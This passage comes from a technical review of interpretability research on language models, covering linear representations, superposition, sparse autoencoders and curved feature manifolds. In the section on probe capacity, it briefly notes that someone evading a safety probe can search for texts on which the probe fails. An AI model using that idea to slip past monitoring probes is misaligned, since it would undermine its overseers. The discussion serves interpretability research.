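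One part of the argument concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that in each of them, the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man". By the formula in the previous section, the logarithm of the odds is the inner product of the final activation λ with the difference between the two output vectors. Setting the two expressions equal gives

λ · [(γ("queen") − γ("king")) − (γ("woman") − γ("man"))] = 0

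for every such context. The two gender differences must therefore be the same, except in directions perpendicular to all these activations. The odds match in this way if the concepts are independent of each other. In real language they often do not, since a text about medieval rulers may favour "king" over "queen" much more strongly than "man" over "woman".

The other part concerns contexts that settle the gender, and it does not need matching odds. Let the final activation be (2, 1) when the next word must be female and (−1, −2) when it must be male, and let v be γ("queen") − γ("king"). To get the predictions right, v must have a large positive inner product with (2, 1) and a large negative one with (−1, −2). A softmax never gives a probability of zero, so a longer v always reduces the error a little more. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reduces the error in small steps,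 so it keeps lengthening v. As v grows, its direction approaches (1, 1), which separates the two contexts by the widest margin. The difference between "woman" and "man" approaches the same direction, because that direction depends only on the two contexts.

This proof covers only one part of the training problem and holds the activations fixed, but a second theorem lets them change under extra assumptions about their starting values. In simulations with three to seven concepts, where the network learned everything together, differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Alignment was weaker in LLaMA-2, though matching concepts still aligned more closely than others. The argument makes linear structure at the last layer unsurprising, but it does not imply that every feature is a direction.

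In the same simulations, the representations of different concepts ended up nearly perpendicular even when the concepts depended on each other. Perpendicular representations are therefore poor evidence that two concepts can vary independently.

### Perpendicular by default

Random vectors in high dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular. If we rotate two random vectors of length 1 together so that the first becomes (1, 0, ..., 0), their cosine is the first coordinate of the second. The squares of the second vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/n on average. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) gives 1/n as the spread of the inner product around zero. This is the variance, so the typical size of the cosine is 1/√n. That is about 0.71 for n = 2, but only 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Two random directions in that model are typically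 within about 1.3 degrees of perpendicular.

Golechha and Nandi used this fact in 2024 to question the right angles that Park and colleagues had reported for hierarchies of concepts. In the theory that predicts those right angles, steering a model by adding a vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over robins. This works only if the vector has the same inner product with the output vectors of "dog" and "robin", so it must be perpendicular to their difference. Likewise, the direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals should be perpendicular to the "animal" vector. Park and colleagues tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and found the predicted right angles in Gemma and LLaMA-3. As Lee and colleagues recount, Golechha and Nandi showed that random concepts can also be nearly perpendicular.

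In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked adequate baselines and described three new ones. The first replaced each parent concept with a random one, so that "animal" might become an unrelated category. The right angle between the parent and the difference between child and parent then disappeared. Lee and colleagues object that this was bound to happen. If m (for "mammal") and r (for the random parent) have length 1 and are perpendicular, then

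(m − r) · r = m · r − r · r = −1,

which corresponds to a cosine of −0.71. The baseline fails to give a right angle because r appears on both sides, whatever the model has learned.

The second baseline kept the sets of words but shuffled the vectors among them, so that a "child" might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its "parent" those three words plus three others. The right angles remained, although the categories were now meaningless. To see why, consider a simplified case in which all the word vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and each set is represented by the average of its word vectors. The inner product of the child with the parent is 3 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/6, from the three shared words. The inner product of the parent with itself is 6 × 1/6 × 1/6, also 1/6. The difference between the child and parent vectors therefore has an inner product of zero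 with the parent, which makes them perpendicular. A right angle can thus arise merely because the child's words are also in the parent's set.

The third baseline removed this overlap by estimating the child and the parent from different words. The right angles then disappeared for the shuffled sets but remained for the real categories. This control, the most informative of the three, suggests that mammal words share a component with other animal words, which neither chance nor overlapping sets can explain. It does not show that the model needs right angles to keep its concepts separate.

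Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation. They first confirmed that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often, and then worked out what this implies for word2vec, an older method that computes word vectors from such statistics. For example, give "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" a co-occurrence score of 1 with themselves, 0.5 within the same branch and 0.1 between plants and animals:

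| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| tree | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| fish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying certain patterns by this table only rescales them. Word2vec in effect finds these patterns and uses the ones with the largest scaling factors as coordinates. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has a factor of 1.7. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, has a factor of 1.3, and patterns that separate flower from tree or bird from fish have a factor of 0.5. The broadest distinction therefore gets a more prominent direction than the finer ones, although nothing in the method refers to categories.

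Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for symmetrical trees of any depth if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance. They found the predicted pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, though the right angles were only approximate. Word statistics are therefore enough to produce this geometry, but the match does not prove that Gemma acquired it this way. If it did, the hierarchy of directions is real but reflects which words occur together, and is not evidence of a special mechanism for categories.

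### The last layer and the middle ones

The theorems of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer, but experiments mostly find the clearest linear features in earlier layers. According to Lee and colleagues, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers, and accuracy for places and dates stops improving about halfway through the network. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for features such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at the 15th layer. Several of the known exceptions to linear representation, including numbers that lie on a spiral, come from the last layer, where the theory should apply best.

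In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) examined 11 models on six scientific topics and found that different kinds of content became easier to separate in deeper layers, rather than being easiest to separate in the middle. The best layer may therefore depend on the feature. A model may need information about whether a request is harmful well before it chooses a word, while the last layer mainly needs the information that decides the next token. This would explain why some features become harder to separate in the last layers, but not why they were linear earlier.

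The usual explanation for linear representation in earlier layers, as described in the previous section, is that directions take little computation to read. Unlike the softmax argument, this applies throughout the network, but nobody has turned it into a proof, and Lee and colleagues call it largely speculative. Until someone does, a researcher who trains a probe on a middle layer has to rely on experiments at that layer.

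*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to these layers. Its method fits a linear map from a concept's activation at an earlier layer to its parent's at a later one, and handles multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" as a member of "baseball player". The paper distinguishes recovering or steering the parent from a stricter test of whether an edit also fits the rest of the hierarchy. For instance, an edit that changed Babe Ruth from a baseball player to a violinist should also make him a musician and no longer an athlete.

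## Superposition: storing more features than there are dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, language models store more features than they have dimensions, and the resulting interference is tolerable because few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely.

### The toy model

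The network receives a list x of m feature strengths, compresses it into d numbers, where d is smaller than m, and then tries to rebuild the list. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The list stands for the activity of an imaginary larger network with a separate neuron for every feature. The toy network computes

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

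The columns of W are the features' representation vectors, so h is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its strength. The second step takes the inner product of h with each representation vector, so the network stores and reads a feature with the same vector. It then adds a constant from the bias vector b to each result and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

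Elhage and colleagues trained this network to represent five features in two dimensions at several levels of sparsity. The last column of the table shows what share of the inputs with any active features have two or more. This share follows from the sparsity alone.

| Sparsity | What the network stores | Inputs with several active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, in perpendicular directions | 100% |
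| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions | 39% |
| 90% | All five features, as a pentagon | 20% |

Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile, because every overlap adds to the error, whether it is positive or negative. The ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless when only one feature is active, because it changes an absent feature's negative reading to zero, which is the correct value.

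The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. The network can drop one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. It then reconstructs them as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are exact unless both features are active together. If each feature is active with probability p and both are equally important, the average squared error is p²/3. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its average value gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its error is about nine times smaller. As features become rarer, the error from dropping one falls in proportion to p, while the error from sharing falls in proportion to p². Elhage and colleagues found that the switch between the two solutions is abrupt, both in their calculations and in trained networks.

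### When interference matters

In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. If the vectors have length 1, the inner products are 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 between non-neighbours. The table shows the readings of features 1 to 5, numbered around the pentagon, before the ReLU and without a bias. Active features have a strength of 1.

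| Active | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves false readings of 0.309 for the two neighbours. A bias of −0.309 would remove those too, but it would also lower the reading of feature 1 to 0.691. The network can compensate by making its vectors longer. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, feature 1 reads 1 and the others read 0. But at strength 0.5, feature 1 now reads only 0.28, and below a strength of about 0.31 it reads 0. Trained networks make a milder adjustment, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

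With two neighbours active, both of their readings are too high, but the ReLU still removes every false reading. Activating features 1 and 3 is much worse, because the strongest reading belongs to feature 2, which is absent. The vectors of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the vector of feature 2, so the activation is the same as if feature 2 were present alone at that strength. No decoder, however complex, could determine from this activation which of the two cases produced it.

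How much interference an overlap causes therefore depends on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions. Features that always occur together end up perpendicular if there is room, and side by side if there is not. When they trained a network on two groups of ten such features in ten dimensions, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular. If language models behave the same way, activations from one narrow kind of text might show little superposition even when the model as a whole has a lot.

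With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, often in separate, perpendicular subspaces. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat structure was at least partly specific to the toy model, and they thought it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

Overlap also complicates the study of a network's weights. If a neuron in the next layer reads feature 1 of the pentagon through that feature's representation vector, it also has a connection of strength 0.309 to feature 2, and this connection may serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to describing a model's mechanisms in general, as opposed to explaining its output on one text at a time.

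### How many features fit

The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but not how many features a larger network could store this way. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active in any text. They required every reading to be within a fixed error ε of the feature's true strength, for every combination of k features.

The answer depends on the decoder. If it can be nonlinear, earlier results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from a few measurements, show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. One such decoder considers every list of feature strengths that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest total strength. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues proved that d must be at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k), and that about k² log m is enough.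 For a million features with ten active at a time, the three formulas give the following values, with natural logarithms and constant factors left out:

- nonlinear decoding, sufficient: 10 × 11.5 = 115
- linear probes, necessary: (100/2.3) × 11.5 = 500
- linear probes, sufficient: 100 × 13.8 ≈ 1,400

The number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, so doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit. It grows much faster with the number of active features. Ten times as many active features require about ten times as many dimensions with a nonlinear decoder, and on the order of a hundred times as many with linear probes.

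To show that k² log m dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues choose the directions at random. Each coordinate of each vector is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every vector has length 1. With enough dimensions, the inner product of every pair is probably smaller than ε/k. The k active features can then add at most k × ε/k = ε to any reading. Because of constant factors, this construction needs about 22,000 dimensions to guarantee an error of at most 0.5 for the million features above, rather than the 1,400 that k² log m alone gives.

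The proof that linear probes need nearly k² dimensions starts with an m × m table of how strongly each feature's probe responds to each feature's representation vector. The diagonal entries, which record each probe's response to its own feature, must be close to 1. The vectors have only d coordinates, so the table has rank at most d, meaning that every row is a combination of the same d or fewer rows. Alon proved that a low-rank table with 1s on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal, so at least one probe responds to the wrong feature.

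One interfering pair is not enough to make a reading too inaccurate, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features (about 24,000 features in the example). If d is too small, every such group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for some probe to respond to at least 2k wrong features. At least k of those responses have the same sign. In a text where exactly k of the features behind these same-sign responses are active, the reading is off by more than ε, which contradicts the requirement.

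Adding a bias and a ReLU after the probe, as in the toy model, doesn't significantly increase the number of features that fit. A ReLU can remove small false readings, but it never reverses the order of two readings, so it cannot separate texts that the probe has ranked wrongly.

These bounds cover the worst combination of features, which may rarely occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of k active features and shows that, with random directions, about k log m dimensions are enough for linear decoding to be likely to succeed. The inner product of two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. If k of these products all had the same sign, they would add up to about k/√d, which is small only if d is much larger than k². Because their signs are random, they partly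 cancel, leaving about √k/√d, so d only has to be much larger than k. For ten active features out of a million, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 per cent, Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 dimensions if there is no other noise.

Vompa confirmed the predicted failure rates in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, but the simulations also used random directions. In a language model, features that often occur together may have related directions, so their interference may add up instead of cancelling. The worst case still matters for safety monitoring, because someone trying to evade a probe can search for texts on which it fails.

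Under the nonlinear bound, models could store features too densely for linear tools to read. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run decoding algorithms that improve their estimate over several steps. But a standard sparse autoencoder computes the strengths of all its atoms in one step and is subject to the limits on linear probes.

None of these results show that language models use the available capacity. Garg and colleagues also point out that the next layer can apply only as many linear probes as it has neurons, so it could not read an exponential number of features one by one. They say this suggests that each layer does more than extract individual features.

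### Evidence from neurons and autoencoders

Researchers first suspected superposition because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but each feature affects both neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity.

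Sparse autoencoders provide more direct evidence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and their weighted sums accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 65 per cent of the largest autoencoder's atoms were never active, but almost 12 million were active at least once. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but the activations of large language models have at most tens of thousands of dimensions. Many atoms had recognisable meanings, such as brain science or errors in code, and changing their strengths changed the model's behaviour to match.

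However, the researchers choose the number of atoms, so it doesn't show how many features the model has. Templeton and colleagues also started from the hypothesis of superposition. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, an autoencoder learned nine atoms for a model that used only six directions. A long list of meaningful atoms could therefore come from a model that combines a few features in many ways.

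Even when superposition is certain, an autoencoder may not recover the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of atoms and sparsity. When all features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three others recovered almost none (one found only 3), although they accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance, close to the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language, the best design recovered 43 per cent and the other three 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common features.

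Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma 2 2B, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some parts at or near random values. The restricted versions did almost as well. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge, against 0.72. One restricted version was only partly random, because its directions could move until their cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. Each direction could therefore gain a learned component of length 0.6, which is large given that two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Still, the result shows that the usual scores cannot establish that an autoencoder has found a model's own features.

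### Random transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a test for learned features should give a clearly different result on it than on a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the original Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For a sample of atoms, a language model wrote an explanation of what made each one active, then used that explanation to judge which tokens activated it.

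In many settings, the scores for trained and random transformers were similar, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding. Consistent embeddings were therefore enough, even without training, to produce atoms that a language model could explain.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the input may already be in superposition, and that random layers preserve that superposition. If an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of D are directions, multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse list. In small experiments, they also found that random layers with a nonlinear step could make data look sparser. They do not know which effect explains the results for transformers.

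The control does not show that trained models lack superposition. A random transformer with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions may also hold token identities in superposition, which would fit the finding that its atoms mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained models, atoms in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests that training adds more abstract features that the standard scores do not measure. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite chess experiments in which autoencoders extracted much more from trained transformers than from random ones.

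### Superposition and scaling laws

As language models get larger, their average prediction error, the loss, falls along a regular curve called a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose superposition as one cause. They trained a variant of the toy model in which some features were more common than others. They controlled how many features the network stored by adjusting weight decay, a part of training that pulls weights towards zero.

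When the network stored only the most common features, its error came from the features it left out, and the effect of adding dimensions depended on how common those were. The error came mostly from interference when the network stored every feature. The squared inner product of two random directions in d dimensions is 1/d on average, so doubling the dimensions should halve the error. Liu and colleagues found this pattern over a wide range of feature frequencies.

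They then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to 1/d with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling d removes about 47 per cent of this part of the loss.

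The overlap result is weak evidence, because random vectors would also produce it and 50,000 output vectors can't all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions. The result for the loss is more informative. Given how often different tokens occur, a model that stored only the most common ones should improve much more slowly with size. However, models with more dimensions usually also have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss comes from processing in the layers, and they have to assume this part falls at a similar rate. Their evidence is also about tokens at the output, while interpretability researchers mostly want to know whether features such as deception or sarcasm share dimensions in the middle layers.

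Each kind of evidence fits superposition, but each also has another possible explanation. A decisive test would have to list the features a model uses, without relying on a method that assumes superposition, and show that there are more features than dimensions. No one has such a list for a language model, and Barez and colleagues' survey still counts superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

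### When overlap helps

Interference, which the toy model mostly treats as noise, can be useful when features often occur together, as "Christmas" and "December" do in real text. Suppose that two words always occur together and a network has only one dimension for both, with a representation vector of 0.707 for each. When both words are present, h is 1.414 and each reading is 0.707 × 1.414 = 1, the correct value. Half of each reading comes from the word itself and half from interference. The squared lengths of the vectors add up to 1, whereas two perpendicular vectors of length 1 would give 2, so weight decay favours the shared arrangement. But if one word did appear alone, both readings would be 0.5 whichever word it was, so the network cannot distinguish them.

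Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this effect by training a toy network on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The features were the words themselves, so they were known from the start. In 81 per cent of test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the network's reading of it. On its own, "Beatles" hardly registered. When related words such as the band members' surnames appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most of the false reading.

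The same network arranged the months in a circle in calendar order. It placed months that often occur together close to each other, and January occurs more often with December and February than with August. "Christmas" lay near December, so the presence of December increased the reading for "Christmas". When all the months appeared together, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out. Although no month was perpendicular to the others, linear probes accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in which months were present. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words met their threshold for it, while 4,073 others required a nonlinear decoder.

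This is consistent with the lower bound for linear probes, which has to hold for every combination of k features, because the 98 per cent is an average over real passages, in which many combinations never occur. A probe can therefore do well on ordinary text by relying partly on context and then fail on unusual text. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination that a model should be able to represent without help from familiar associations.

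The arrangement a network learns depends on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, they arranged them in opposite pairs, like those Elhage and colleagues found, and with 12 they made every feature perpendicular to the rest. In the network trained on Wikipedia, clusters of related words weakened as the number of dimensions grew, but returned when training included weight decay. These networks ignore word order and do not predict text, so the results offer a possible explanation for clusters and circles in language models, but not direct evidence of how they arise.

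### What superposition leaves unexplained

Jake Mendel of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that superposition is at best an incomplete account of activation space because it does not explain where each feature is placed. If an autoencoder worked perfectly, researchers would have an accurate description of every atom and know exactly when it was active. They could then build a substitute space with the same features in different, nearly perpendicular directions. Mendel argues that this substitute would lack information that the model can use. In the original space, the days of the week lie in order on a circle, and atoms with related meanings lie close together. The basic superposition hypothesis is only that overlaps should be small, so it does not predict which features should overlap. Copying the original directions exactly would reproduce this structure without explaining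 it.

It is unclear how common such structure is. When Engels and colleagues examined about 2,000 clusters of atoms from the language model Mistral 7B, only the days of the week and the months clearly stood out. But they inspected the clusters in two-dimensional plots, which could have hidden more complicated shapes. Related atoms also tend to lie close together. This pattern is much more widespread, and the basic hypothesis does not predict it either.

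Mendel considered two kinds of theory that might fill the gap. One would keep superposition and add rules for how features are placed. The other would replace superposition and explain the success of autoencoders as a side effect. For example, in a space where the distance between two sentences reflects how much their meanings differ, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. An autoencoder might learn atoms for "blue" and "boat" from these clusters even if the model computed with distances and never used the two directions separately. Mendel thought a replacement more likely, but did not propose a specific one.

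The results of Prieto and colleagues suggest a possible added rule, that features which occur together should have overlapping directions, but they also found a case it cannot explain. They trained a network to name the compass direction from one US city to another, showing it each pair of 1,000 cities only once so that no two cities occurred together more often than others. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because it could find the direction by subtracting coordinates. Linear probes trained on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of the rest, accounting for 98 per cent of the variance. The network's accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 per cent when they kept just these two coordinates in the city vectors, but fell to 22 per cent when they removed just the coordinates.

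This map needs no superposition, because it has only two features in two dimensions, each with a continuous range of values. An orderly shape can therefore mean that many separate features overlap according to how often they occur together, or that the network calculates with a few continuous features. Both explanations are plausible for the months in a language model, because neighbouring months occur together in text and a model may also need to count forward from one month to another.

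## Features that lie on curves and surfaces

A feature manifold is the curve or surface that activations trace as one feature runs through its values. To combine such shapes with the idea that activations are sums, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few features that are active.

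Here mᵢ is the current value of feature i, a point on that feature's curve or surface, and fᵢ places this point in activation space. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle in the first two of three dimensions, starting with Monday at (1, 0, 0), and formality lies on a straight line along the third. Tuesday is a seventh of a turn from Monday, so it contributes (0.62, 0.78, 0). A formality of 0.5 contributes (0, 0, 0.5), and the activation is their sum, (0.62, 0.78, 0.5).

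Straight directions are a special case of this formula. If every feature's shape is a ray, each term is a strength multiplied by a fixed vector, and the formula becomes the sum of directions from *Toy Models of Superposition*. A curved feature occupies more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. For example, one number locates a day on the circle, but the circle lies in a plane, which has two dimensions. In this model, superposition means that the dimensions occupied by each feature add up to more than the space has. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to get exact results and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

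Features can also vary in strength. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write each term as a strength multiplied by a vector of length 1, whose direction gives the feature's value. As the strength falls to zero, the curve shrinks to the origin. If the circle of days lies in a plane that does not pass through the origin, its shrinking copies form a cone. The cone is not smooth at its tip, so even one feature can form a smooth manifold at a fixed strength but not when its strength varies.

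### Days and months on circles

Engels and colleagues searched for such features without choosing beforehand which concepts to examine. They grouped sparse-autoencoder atoms with similar directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. They plotted the results using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In GPT-2 small, the groups for days, for months and for years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. The researchers also scored 1,000 groups on how poorly they split into simpler features, and these three ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

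To test whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. At the token for the starting day, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation's first five principal components to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in it to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

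The fitted circle is weak evidence about shape, because a linear map from five dimensions, with an added constant, can usually send six of the seven daily averages to any six chosen points in a plane. The autoencoder's plane is better evidence, because the autoencoder wasn't trained to find a circle. Engels and colleagues measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a negative number means the intervention worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01 and the fitted circle gave −2.58. When they reused both at layer 6, the plane gave −2.32 but the circle gave 0.03.

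These interventions show that the model uses the circle to identify the starting day or month, but not that it does the addition on the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too, yet it correctly answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. This is consistent with the earlier interventions, since moving the starting month on the circle changes one of the numbers to be added.

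Researchers also dispute whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* repeats this test in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along the direction that separates late from early times, after removing that direction's component along the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

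With the phrase "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, along the line between the centre and one of the two days. Uncertainty therefore did not produce points between the days on the edge of the circle either. In these tests, the feature behaved like seven separate states arranged in a circle. But weekdays are discrete, and the same tests might give different results for a continuous concept such as colour.

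### Numbers on a helix

The model's use of a curve is better documented for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They describe each number a by nine values: a itself, and the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A matrix turns these nine values into an activation. With only one period, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, the shape of a coiled spring, which goes round a circle while moving along a line. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but differ on the circle with period 100 and along the line.

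To test the helix fit, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation at that number with the helix fit's approximation of the activation for the right number, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. For comparison, they inserted the actual activation, a reconstruction from its top nine principal components, or a nine-term polynomial fit. They also ran the test on five other tasks. The table gives the rise at the best layer.

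| Task | Actual activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86 per cent of the effect of the actual activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable values does not by itself explain the result. On three of the other tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, which suggests that the activations contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

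Circles are useful for addition because adding two numbers means adding two angles. On the circle with period 10, the number 7 is 0.7 of a turn and 5 is 0.5 of a turn. They add up to 1.2 turns, which ends at the position of 2, the last digit of 12. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLPs in later layers convert it into an answer.

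Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(p + q) = cos p · cos q − sin p · sin q,

which involve multiplying coordinates and so cannot be a linear operation on the two helices. The evidence for a helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama than in the other two models. Feucht and colleagues do find that Llama uses the periods 2, 5 and 10 when it adds months, although a year has 12. The curve that matters for the calculation therefore seems to be the one for numbers in general, not the circle of months.

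### Counting characters in a line

The most complete study of a curved feature is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Models learn to do this without being explicitly trained to. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model predicting the next token must determine whether the next word will fit, but its input doesn't include the tokens' lengths. The researchers tested the model on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

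They averaged the layer-2 activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variation among the 150 averages, and the averages formed a twisting curve within those dimensions. Ten atoms from a relative of the sparse autoencoder covered the curve, each active over a stretch that overlapped with its neighbours'. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

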